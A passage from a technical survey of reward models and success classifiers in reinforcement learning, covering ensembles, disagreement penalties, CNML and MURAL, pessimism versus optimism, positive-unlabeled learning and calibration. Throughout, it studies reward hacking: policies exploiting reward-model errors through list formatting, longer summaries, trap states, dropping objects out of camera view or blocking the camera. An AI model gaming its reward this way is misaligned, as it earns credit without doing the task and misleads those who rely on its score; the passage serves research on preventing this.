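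Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference labels on two of their three tasks. To find out what makes ensemble members differ, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Test accuracy was almost identical across the 25. For the largest size on a summarization task, it was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

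The reward models' scores diverged on outputs selected for high scores. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave the winner an average score of 2.88. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network gave it 2.63, and those from other networks gave it 2.35. For unselected summaries, all three averages were 0.67. The selected summaries were better by all three measures, but part of the apparent gain was the selecting model's own error, and models with the same pretraining shared some of that error.

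Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the starting policy when the ensemble members had 3 billion parameters each.

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
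| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Different pretraining helped, but the cautious rules generally did no better than the mean, much as the penalty added nothing to the discriminator ensemble in the robot experiments. The exception was summaries scored by smaller reward models, where the cautious rules did slightly better. Coste and colleagues found a clearer advantage for cautious rules, but they flipped a quarter of the labels and searched over up to 12,500 responses. Cautious rules may therefore help mainly when errors are frequent or the search is intense.

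Taking the minimum or median score also poses a problem for reward models trained on comparisons. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine a reward only up to a constant for that prompt, so two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still give different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term to fix this constant. Success classifiers avoid the problem because labels of success and failure set the level directly.

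Reinforcement learning again caused more damage than selection. With the smallest reward models and the weakest KL penalty on summaries, the average reward from the larger judge was −1.78 for a single model, −1.31 for an ensemble with shared pretraining and −0.82 for one with different pretraining. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, all three were close to −0.4. Weakening the penalty therefore lowered the reward for the ensembles too, though by less than for the single model.

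Eisenstein and colleagues also identified forms of exploitation that every ensemble member rewarded. In training for helpfulness, the share of replies in list form rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. In training for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensembles prevented none of this because their members had all learned to associate the same surface features with quality. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move its outputs far from the boundary between good and bad, to places where every member extrapolates in the same direction. The block at x = 3 is a simple example. The same problem could occur in robotics if five success classifiers all treated a closed gripper as evidence of a completed grasp.

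### A convergence theorem and its assumption

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that averaging enough reward models removes the damage from reward errors under certain conditions. Under a KL penalty of weight w, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/w), where r is the response's reward. If a reward model overrates a response by 1, the response's relative probability grows by a further factor of e^(1/w), which is about 2.7 when w is 1 and about 22,000 when w is 0.1. Halving the error in the second case reduces the factor to about 150, so a modest improvement in the reward model can matter greatly when the KL penalty is weak.

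The theorem bounds the true reward lost by optimizing a policy against the mean of n reward models, drawn independently from the same distribution, instead of a perfect reward model. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble halves it. But the proof assumes that the reward models' errors average to zero for every response. This corresponds to ρ = 0 in the variance formula, and it excludes the shared preferences for lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work. The theorem also covers only the mean, so it does not explain when a disagreement penalty helps.

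### Discounting rewards by two kinds of disagreement

A much larger effect appears in Singha (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, which reports up to 93.6% fewer visits to deceptive states. The agent moves around a grid in which the goal pays 10, each step costs 0.1, and a trap pays 4 although entering it is against the true objective. Instead of subtracting a penalty, the method divides the estimated value μ of an action by a measure of uncertainty:

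μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here σ_m is the disagreement among five estimates of long-run value, and σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated annotators. The constants α and β are both 0.5, and λ is 2.

On the smallest grid, trap visits fell from 16.2 without discounting to about 0. The design limits what this implies for success classifiers. The ensemble estimates how much reward will follow an action, not whether the task is done, so its members can all learn the trap's reward correctly and agree that the trap is valuable. The disagreement also comes partly from the annotators, and Singha programs one of them to be noisier at the traps, which marks the deceptive states in advance. That annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere. When Singha removes the annotators' disagreement and keeps the ensemble's, trap visits rise to 4. This is still far below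 16.2, and it is the more relevant result for an ensemble alone.

It is also unclear whether the agent completes the task. Its reported true return of −4.0 matches an episode of 40 steps at −0.1 each that never reaches the goal, while its observed return of 9.1 matches reaching the goal in nine steps. The paper states the gap between the two returns as 3.2, but they differ by 13.1. For the largest grid, it reports 10 trap visits for the same method in one comparison and 274 in another, both over the last 100 episodes. An agent can avoid every trap without completing the task, so trap avoidance needs to be reported with a reliable measure of success.

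Division has another weakness: when values are negative, it makes uncertain actions more attractive. An action worth −1 keeps that value if the uncertainty is zero, but rises to −0.5 if the divisor is 2. Singha proves that the formula penalizes uncertainty only for positive values. Rewards computed as log p from a success classifier are always negative, so subtracting a penalty is safer for them.

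### Choosing λ: safety against learning speed

A larger λ makes uncertain false positives less attractive, but it does the same to real successes that look new. Suppose the robot completes the task for the first time in an unusual pose, and the five classifiers return 0.95, 0.60, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.13. Two cases to compare with this success are a familiar failure, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the unfamiliar false positive from the table.

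| λ | Unusual success | Familiar failure | Unfamiliar false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 7 | −0.11 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The real but unusual success drops below the familiar failure when λ passes 4.5, but the false positive does so only when λ passes about 6.6. No λ in this example makes the policy seek the unusual success while avoiding the false positive, because the classifiers disagree about both to a similar degree. A small λ is still useful once the policy has found familiar successes, since 0.12 is enough to rank those above the false positive. Before that, the penalty mostly delays the discovery of any success.

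Retraining can ease the conflict. If a person labels the unusual success, the members learn to agree on a high score, and the penalty on that state disappears. If the classifier is fixed, the members keep disagreeing no matter how often the robot returns to the state. If retraining automatically labels visited states as negatives, as in VICE, the members may instead learn to agree on a low score. A large λ is therefore hardest to justify when nobody can label new successes.

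The experiments show the same tension. Singha reports that the agent sometimes returned to the traps when λ was below 2, and that values above 10 reduced exploration and final returns. Lee and colleagues, using a different reward scale, found both problems within a range of 0.0001 to 0.1. Some methods do the opposite and add disagreement to the reward as a bonus for exploration. Choosing λ in practice requires a short series of training runs that record true success as well as the learned score, because a policy that has stopped exploring can look safe.

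### Cheaper substitutes

Running five large networks for every reward takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to share most of it. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes merging specialized parts of one reward model, reviews several. One gives a single network several small output layers. Another trains several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the same large network. In the comparison the paper cites, the adapters protected better against exploitation than the output layers. A further option averages the weights of several trained models into one network. It takes no more computation to run than a single model, but it returns only one score, so it can't measure disagreement.

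Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. They take the vector e of features that the network computes just before its final layer, and compare it with the features of the training data:

U = b √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

The matrix M is the sum of eᵢeᵢᵀ over all training examples, plus a small constant that keeps it invertible, and b is a scaling factor. The uncertainty U is larger in directions where the training data vary less. If there are two features, and M is 1,000 for the first and 10 for the second, a unit step along the second gives ten times as much uncertainty as one along the first.

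This measure does not depend on disagreement, so it keeps rising as the features move away from the data, even where five separate classifiers would all return 0.999999. It could detect a case like the block at x = 3 if the features keep growing, but not a false positive whose features match those of a real success. An image of the wrong drawer open would be one such false positive if the network encodes little more than the fact that a drawer is open. The theorem behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network, but in tests where the true reward was known, Zhang and colleagues found that U tracked the reward model's actual error.

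Zhang and colleagues also argue that penalizing each response separately is too pessimistic. Suppose classifier A scores two states 0.9 and 0.5, and classifier B scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The minimum rule gives both states 0.5, although each state gets 0.9 from one of the classifiers. They instead look for the plausible reward model that gives the policy's behavior as a whole the lowest score. If A and B are the only candidates and the policy visits both states equally often, that score is an average of 0.7. In their experiments on dialogue and summarization, this approach produced better policies than penalizing each response separately.

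Ensemble members that share a network body also share what it has learned and what it has missed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that members differed more usefully when they were pretrained separately than when they were only fine-tuned separately. This suggests that several success detectors fine-tuned from one vision-language model would have highly correlated errors, and that adding a detector from an independently trained model could help more than adding several more copies of the first.

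## Classifiers that stay undecided on new states, and the cost of caution to exploration

A disagreement penalty can push the reward for a new state below the reward for a familiar failure. Conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML) also prevents confident scores on new states, but it leaves those scores near one half, well above the score of a familiar failure, so the policy has an incentive to visit them. Whether such visits are desirable depends on how much harm a mistaken one does and whether the score is corrected afterwards.

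### Fitting the classifier under both labels

To score a state s, CNML measures how well the classifier can fit each of the two possible labels:

1. Add s to the training data as a success, refit the classifier, and record the probability a that it now gives to success at s.
2. Add s to the original data as a failure instead, refit, and record the probability b that this second classifier gives to failure at s.
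3. Divide a by a + b.

With θ₁ for the weights after the first refit and θ₀ for the weights after the second, the score is

p(s) = p_θ₁(success | s) / [ p_θ₁(success | s) + p_θ₀(failure | s) ]

The division is needed because a and b come from different classifiers and do not add up to 1. If the data contain many failures similar to s, then a is small and b is close to 1, so the score is low. If nothing in the data resembles s, a flexible network can fit either label, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the score is about one half. *MURAL*, which applies CNML to success classifiers, cites a proof that this rule minimizes worst-case regret, meaning the shortfall against a learner that knows the true labels but not which state the test will use.

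In the block example, an ordinary classifier trained on a failure at x = 0 and a success at x = 1 gave a block at x = 3 a score above 0.999999. CNML gives that block a much lower score with the same kind of classifier, whose logit is a straight line in x. If the added label at x = 3 is success, the line can fit all three points, and the probability of success there approaches 1. If the added label is failure, no straight line can fit failures at 0 and 3 with a success between them, and the best fit gives failure at x = 3 a probability of 0.78. The score is therefore 1/(1 + 0.78), or 0.56. The labelled success at x = 1 scores 0.67, so it again ranks above the false positive.

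This protection depends on how flexible the classifier is. With 100 failures at x = 0 and 100 successes at x = 1, a single added failure at x = 3 barely moves the line, so the probability b falls almost to zero and the score at x = 3 returns to nearly 1. A network flexible enough to fit the extra failure without changing its predictions at the other points would keep the score near one half. CNML also leaves a high score on a false positive, such as the wrong drawer, if the network cannot fit a failure label for it without lowering the scores of real successes.

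### A score that falls with each visit

CNML has an exact solution when the classifier has a separate parameter for each state and nothing learned about one state affects another. Let G be the number of times a state appears among the success examples, and N the number of times the policy has visited it, with every visit labelled a failure as in VICE. After one more success label, the best-fitting success probability is (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). After one more failure label instead, the best-fitting failure probability is (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

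p = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2)

An ordinary classifier would return G/(N + G).

| State | G | N | Ordinary score | CNML score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Visited eight times | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Ten success examples, no visits | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| Ten success examples, 100 visits | 10 | 100 | 0.09 | 11/112 = 0.10 |

For a state outside the success examples, the CNML score is 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of previous visits, so it works like the bonus that some exploration methods give for rarely visited states. It also limits the reward a policy can gain from an unfamiliar false positive. Over 100 visits, a fixed score of 0.99 would give a total reward of 99, while a score that starts at one half and falls after every visit would give about 4.2. This limit depends on retraining the classifier. With a frozen classifier, the state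 would keep giving a reward of one half, and a policy that had found no real success might settle there.

In the last row of the table, a real success visited 100 times scores about the same as a failure visited eight times, because the method has counted all 100 visits as failures. *MURAL* reduces this problem by drawing equal numbers of success examples and visited states for each refit. Even so, if every state drawn were the same success, G would equal N and the score would be one half, no higher than for a state the policy has never seen.

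### MURAL: one gradient step in place of a full refit

Refitting a neural network twice for every state is too slow for reinforcement learning. In the MURAL experiments, a full refit took 15 to 21 seconds per state, so a training round of 1,000 steps would have taken four to six hours. MURAL instead uses meta-learning to train starting weights from which the network can adapt quickly. It labels states from the existing data first as successes, then as failures, and adjusts the starting weights until a single gradient step is enough to fit the data with the added label. To score a new state, it takes one step for each label and normalizes the results.

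This takes eight or nine milliseconds per state, 1,600 to 2,300 times faster than full refitting. A whole training round takes 1.4 to 2 times as long as with an ordinary classifier. The method gives more weight to training states close to the one it is scoring, to make the single step accurate. This weighting assumes that distance between inputs is meaningful, which is easier to arrange for coordinates than for camera images. All seven test tasks used coordinates and joint positions.

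The tasks, all simulated, were two mazes, a robot arm pushing a puck, lifting a ball and opening a door, a four-legged robot crossing a maze, and a robot hand moving an object. Each came with 150 success examples, and the researchers ran every method five times. They compared MURAL with several alternatives:

- VICE, alone and with an added novelty bonus
- a method that learns the number of steps remaining to the goal
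- exploration methods that seek novelty without using success examples
- ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarded either only at the goal or by straight-line distance to it

MURAL learned faster than VICE and the steps-to-goal method, and it often reached a higher final success rate than most of the alternatives. It also generally did better than the distance reward.

The researchers plotted the rewards in a maze to find out why ordinary classifiers did badly. A classifier trained until its loss stopped falling gave no learning signal away from the successes, because any sharp boundary between the successes and the visited states fits the labels, and training does not favor a reward that rises towards the goal. Stopping training early or penalizing large weights produced a smoother reward, but it peaked in the wrong places, and the policy got stuck at these local optima. With VICE, for example,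 the agent moved to places close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall.

When the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, they found that both the meta-learning and the success examples mattered. Taking a single gradient step from ordinary starting weights, without meta-learning, did much worse. So did training the CNML classifier on visited states alone and adding its output to an ordinary classifier's reward. The full method visited only about 70% of the maze, mostly the parts that led towards the goal. When the researchers shuffled the coordinates so that neighboring places no longer had similar inputs, MURAL was less effective but still solved the maze in most runs, while VICE failed. MURAL's advantage therefore comes partly from counting visits, and much of the rest comes from generalizing from the success examples.

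These experiments measured success and exploration but did not count false positives, so they are stronger evidence that CNML helps a policy find its first success than that it prevents exploitation.

Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Diversify & Conquer*, get a similar score without refitting. They train one network with several output heads, all of which fit the labelled data. An extra loss term makes the heads' predictions statistically independent on points drawn at random from the whole state space. If one of two heads returns 1 at an unexplored point and the other returns 0, the average is one half. Computing this score takes a single pass through the network. The loss term deliberately produces disagreement that would arise only by chance in an ordinary ensemble, and the resulting score draws the policy toward points where the heads disagree.

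In tests on six simulated tasks with several separate goals, Cho and colleagues' method was the only one that consistently reached the goals quickly. One rival, *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (2023), uses meta-learned CNML to choose practice goals, and it tended to concentrate on whichever direction it had explored first. Cho and colleagues say their own method is difficult to scale to images.

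### When to seek uncertain states and when to avoid them

Suppose the only route to the goal passes through unfamiliar states, which five classifiers score at 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3. A disagreement penalty with λ = 2 reduces the reward for these states to −0.1. A familiar failure state that all five classifiers score at 0.1 keeps its reward of 0.1, so before its first success the policy gets more reward by staying there. Under CNML, the new states get a reward of about 0.5 and a failure state visited eight times gets 0.1, so the policy moves on to the new states. The same preference would also lead it to an unfamiliar false positive.

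These attitudes are known in reinforcement learning theory as pessimism and optimism, and both can start from the same estimate of uncertainty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that raises its value estimates in directions of feature space where it has little data. In their work on language models, Zhang and colleagues instead subtract a very similar quantity.

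Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* how much optimism can help under favorable conditions. Their agent has recordings of earlier behavior but no rewards for them. It learns a reward model from its own experience and labels each recorded state with the predicted reward plus a novelty bonus. The bonus is based on the error of a network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on states the agent has visited, and this error stays large where the agent has not been.

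The tests covered 12 simulated tasks in which the agent had to discover the reward for itself. Optimistic labels worked nearly as well as true reward labels on the nine tasks without camera images, but the gap was larger on the three image-based tasks. Labelling every recorded state with the lowest possible reward worked less well than optimistic labels, as did using the predicted reward alone. In the mazes, an agent trained on the predicted reward alone explored much less of the space. Optimistic labels had a smaller advantage on the hand-manipulation tasks, where Li and colleagues periodically reset the reward model to prevent overfitting. The resets made the predicted reward encourage exploration too.

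In these experiments, the environment returned the true reward for every state the agent visited, so an overestimate did not last long after the first visit. A success classifier's overestimates are corrected only if someone provides reliable labels for the visited states, so the case for optimism depends on those labels. If a person regularly labels the highest-scoring states, an optimistic score wastes a few attempts but produces a useful training example. A pessimistic reward is safer when the classifier is fixed and nobody labels those states, because the policy can then collect the mistaken reward indefinitely.

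Even a reliable label comes too late if the mistake is permanent, as when a robot breaks the object it was meant to move. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent for such situations. The agent considers a set of world models that together account for, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. It can also hand control to a human mentor. According to the paper, the purpose of this pessimism is to discourage novelty.

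*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes pessimism as reducing overestimates but adding underestimates. Pessimism gives the best worst-case guarantee when an agent must learn from a fixed dataset, but it is not the best choice for every problem. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) cites a result for the simplest setting, where an agent uses fixed data to make a single choice among several actions. Optimistic, pessimistic and neutral rules are all optimal there in the worst case, and each can do best on particular problems. Optimism may do better when good actions are rare in the data, because their estimates are then the most uncertain. A real success in an unusual pose is similar, since it is a good outcome that is rare in the data.

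The balance between caution and exploration can also change during training. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes adding an optimistic adjustment to the policy's objective and decaying it to zero. The policy tries uncertain actions early, and the final objective is unaffected. With a success classifier, this schedule would make most sense if people labelled states early in training, when the policy was visiting the most uncertain ones.

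### Shorter routes scored as failures

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* tests what is lost when a method gives low scores to every state outside the demonstrations, as the goal-proximity method of Lee and colleagues does. People often demonstrate tasks through awkward controls, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time, so their demonstrations reach the goal by a slow route.

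In a small grid world, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, and took 32 steps. The agent could also move diagonally, which allowed a route of 24 steps. The goal-proximity method and the other existing methods all averaged more than 32 steps.

The proposed remedy gives intermediate values to some of the new states. It runs the proximity network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. A state counts as reliable if its predictions vary no more than those for the most uncertain demonstrated state. When an attempt passes through two reliable states, the method fills in values for the states between them. Suppose one reliable state is 32 demonstrated steps from the goal, the other is the goal itself, and the agent took 24 steps between them. The halfway state then gets the value of a state 16 steps from the goal, which is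 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44. The original method would have trained it towards zero. New states that do not lie between two reliable ones still get zero.

With this change, the agent averaged 25.2 steps in the grid world. In a larger maze, where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the normal acceleration, it needed about 100 steps, compared with about 113 for the original proximity method and 264 for the demonstrations. The original method was already much faster than the demonstrator, and its caution slowed the agent by only about a tenth in that maze. Caution did more harm in a simulated cube-picking task, where the original method failed to learn a useful policy. On the real robot, the new policy took 12 seconds, while a policy that imitated the joystick demonstrations took 100 seconds. That comparison shows the benefit of going beyond the demonstrations, but it does not isolate the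 effect of scoring new states as failures.

Removing the caution all at once also failed. The method replaces most of the filled-in values with zero early in training and uses more of them as training continues. When the researchers used all of them from the start on a simulated picking task, the network became overconfident in its early guesses and the policy did not learn the task. The grid-world result was also sensitive to pretraining. With ten rounds on the demonstrations instead of two, the average rose to 33.5 steps, slightly longer than the demonstration.

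### Real successes labelled as failures

An overly cautious classifier can give low scores even to states that reach the goal. As a policy improves, more of the states that VICE, MURAL and adversarial imitation learning label as negatives are real successes. Xu and Denil point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2020) that the classifier can then separate negatives from positives only by irrelevant details, such as the lighting in the success examples. Its scores for real successes fall, and the policy stops improving.

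Their solution is to treat the policy's states as unlabelled, a mixture in which an assumed fraction η are successes. Write R₁ for the average loss when the correct label is success and R₀ for the average loss when it is failure. The classifier minimizes

η R₁(success examples) + max( −β, R₀(policy states) − η R₀(success examples) )

The subtraction removes the loss that successes in the mixture would add if they counted as failures, estimated from the success examples. Without the lower limit −β, where β is a small constant or zero, a flexible network could overfit by driving the difference far below zero.

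For example, suppose 40% of the policy's states are successes, and the classifier scores every success at 0.9 and every failure at 0.1. Treating all of the policy's states as failures gives an average loss of 0.98, of which 0.92 comes from the real successes. Training would reduce the loss mainly by lowering the scores of those successes. Subtracting 0.4 times the average loss on the success examples, when they are also treated as failures, removes the 0.92 and leaves 0.06, which comes entirely from real failures.

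Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated walker and on two robot-arm tasks with camera images: lifting a toy banana and stacking one block on another. They ran each method five times. On the walker, all methods did nearly as well as the expert. On lifting, the new method learned much faster than standard adversarial imitation and came close to the expert, and on stacking it reached a much higher peak. The classifiers' scores on the lifting task support the explanation. During training, the standard classifier accepted fewer and fewer of the successful demonstrations it had not trained on, while the new classifier kept accepting all of them. Both classifiers rejected nearly all of a separate set of failures.

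The method requires a good value of η. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best, while a low value led the classifier to reject almost everything and a high value led it to accept failures as well, which would make it exploitable. The true fraction that η represents rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed. They mention this as a possible reason why performance on both arm tasks eventually leveled off and declined.

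Other researchers have applied the same idea outside robot rewards. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses it to train goal-reaching agents on recorded data. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) uses it for language models, where a low-scoring answer may be a correct alternative to the reference answer.

Xu and Denil also used positive-unlabeled learning to make a reward more cautious. A separate network predicts the reward, and the classifier judges whether a state resembles those with known rewards. If the classifier's score is 0.5 or lower, the policy receives zero reward. This stopped the policy from exploiting the reward by dropping the banana while the gripper was out of view or by blocking the camera so that no objects were visible. On lifting and stacking, policies trained this way did about as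 well as policies trained on the true reward. On the walker, taking the minimum over an ensemble of reward models helped at first, but the policy later deteriorated because none of the models made reliable predictions.

Giving zero reward to unfamiliar states could have blocked exploration, but the reward data in these experiments came from every stage of an earlier policy's training, from random movement to expert performance. This data probably covered most of the states on the way to success. A classifier trained only on images of the finished task would lack that coverage, so the same rule could give zero reward to many of those states.

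## Calibration and confidence thresholds

Xu and Denil gave zero reward to any state that their classifier scored at 0.5 or lower. With a cutoff like this, the size of a score matters as well as its rank. The cutoff is easier to choose if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, about half of the states that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.5 are successes. Engineers can improve calibration after training without changing the network, but this does little to prevent exploitation.

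### Measuring calibration

A success classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the states it scores at p are successes. A finite test set rarely contains many states with exactly the same score, so researchers group similar scores into bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between prediction and outcome over M bins of equal width:

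ECE = Σ (n_m / n) | success rate in bin m − mean score in bin m |

Here n_m is the number of states in bin m and n is the total. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues apply the formula to the network's confidence in whichever class it predicts. The version above uses the probability of success because training pushes a policy toward high success scores. The table gives a worked example with 200 held-out states.

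| Scores | States | Mean score | Success rate | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.060 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.090, and two-thirds of it comes from the top bin. When a policy is optimized for high scores, most of its scores will fall in that bin, so the calibration gap of 0.20 there is more relevant than the average.

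Overconfidence of this kind is common. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was far more confident than its accuracy justified, while a much older five-layer design was nearly calibrated. As in the block example, a network can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the same test data rose.

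A low ECE does not make a score useful as a reward. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a robot's current attempt will succeed. In simulated tests where the robot succeeded about 90% of the time, a baseline that returned the average success rate for every attempt had the lowest ECE, 0.017, compared with 0.062 for the paper's own method. But the paper's method rated a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success 87.6% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the baseline.

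### Temperature scaling

The most popular correction divides every logit by a single positive number, the temperature T:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−h/T))

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards one half, and a temperature below 1 moves scores towards 0 or 1. To choose the temperature T, an engineer freezes the network, collects fresh labelled examples, and finds the value that minimizes cross-entropy on them. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this search is easy, with a single best value as long as the classifier gets at least one of these examples wrong.

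If the classifier labels every calibration example correctly, the loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, and temperature scaling pushes every score towards 0 or 1. This could easily happen with a success classifier calibrated on a few dozen clear images of finished and unfinished tasks. Mattei and Loureiro warn that a calibration set this small makes overconfidence worse, and they suggest keeping T at or above 1.

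Temperature scaling cannot change which state scores highest, because dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order. The table applies it to the block example, where the classifier's logit is 6x − 3 and a block at x = 3 is a false positive.

| State | Logit | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled failure, x = 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Labelled success, x = 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
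| False positive, x = 3 | 15 | >0.999999 | 0.993 | 0.95 |

A temperature of 5 lowers the false positive's score to 0.95 but also lowers the real success's score to 0.65, so the false positive still ranks higher. Platt scaling, another standard correction, multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, which also preserves the order if the multiplier is positive. Isotonic regression, also standard, fits a rising step function, so it can give two states the same score but cannot reverse their order.

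Temperature scaling changes the size of rewards, so it can change which behavior earns the most over an episode. Suppose the reward is the classifier's success probability p and the policy can choose between two three-step routes. The first passes through one state with a logit of 6 and two with a logit of −6. The second passes through three states with a logit of −1. Without scaling, the first route earns 1.00 and the second earns 0.81. With T = 3, they earn 1.12 and 1.25, so the second route becomes the better choice. If the reward is the logit itself, scaling divides every reward by T and leaves the best policy unchanged, unless the reward also includes a term that is not divided by T, such as a fixed penalty per step.

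### Calibration after the policy changes

Whether a classifier is calibrated depends on the mix of states it scores. Suppose 1,000 held-out states score about 0.9 and 900 of them are successes, so the classifier is calibrated at that score. One of the 100 failures shows the arm in an odd pose. If the policy learns to produce that pose until it accounts for half of the states scored at 0.9, and the other half keeps the original mix, the success rate at that score drops to 45%, even though the classifier still gives each state the same score as before.

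Guo, Pleiss and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty when this assumption fails, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. Accuracy and calibration both deteriorated as the data shifted, according to the summary in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). The comparison did not include shifts caused by a policy optimized for high scores.

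Recalibrating on the policy's recent attempts can restore the match between scores and success rates, but it requires new labels each time. Huang, Gu and colleagues recalibrated VLAConf this way, fitting new Platt scaling parameters for each altered set of tasks. Even then, changes in lighting or instruction wording sometimes produced large losses, although the robot usually succeeded. They suggest that a few confident mistakes about failed attempts caused these losses.

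### Thresholds and base rates

With a threshold, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The policy no longer gains by raising a score from 0.95 to 0.999999, so the block at x = 3 earns no more than the real success. But it still earns as much, because any threshold that accepts the real success also accepts this false positive.

The right threshold depends on how often the policy succeeds. Early in training, successes are rare, and even a low false-positive rate can produce more mistaken rewards than correct ones. For example, if a policy completes the task in 10 of 1,000 episodes, a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate would reward about 20 failures and at most 10 successes.

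| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 5% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| Strict | 60% | 0.2% | 6 | about 2 | 75% |

Recall is the share of real successes that the detector accepts. In this example, the odds that an episode is a real success are 10 to 990 before any judgment. To get the odds among rewarded episodes, multiply those odds by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, which is 18 for the lenient threshold and 300 for the strict one.

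The strict threshold misses a third of the successes that the lenient one would reward. It also gives sparser rewards, one every 125 episodes instead of one every 17, so a policy on a physical robot could practise for hours between rewards. The strict threshold has less benefit when the policy succeeds half the time. Per 1,000 episodes, the lenient threshold then rewards 450 successes and 25 failures, so 95% of its rewards are already correct, while the strict one rewards only 300 successes and one failure. This is a reason to lower the threshold as the policy improves, provided that the false-positive rate stays low.

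The false-positive rate can rise from 0.2% towards 100% if the policy learns to produce one kind of failure that scores above the strict threshold. Temperature scaling does not prevent this. With T = 2, a threshold of 0.8 accepts exactly the states that a threshold of 0.94 accepts on the original scores. Calibrating the scores this way makes a threshold easier to interpret but does not change which sets of states a threshold can select.

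### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

The strict threshold produces more false negatives (real successes that earn no reward) but fewer false positives. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu et al., 2024) argues that this is usually a good trade. Its experiments trained agents in three games with sparse rewards: *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game; Minigrid, where the agent must touch objects in a given order; and Crafter, a survival game. In addition to the game's own reward, the agents received one from a vision-language model, based on how closely their behavior matched a written instruction. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this model rewarded agents for falling off cliffs.

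One experiment compared false negatives with false positives by replacing the learned model with one that used the game's internal state and introduced errors deliberately. One version removed the reward from x% of the correct places. The other kept every correct reward but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The false positives reduced the final score more, although each was worth only 0.1. However, x% of the map may contain many more places than x% of the correct places, so the experiment does not show that one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

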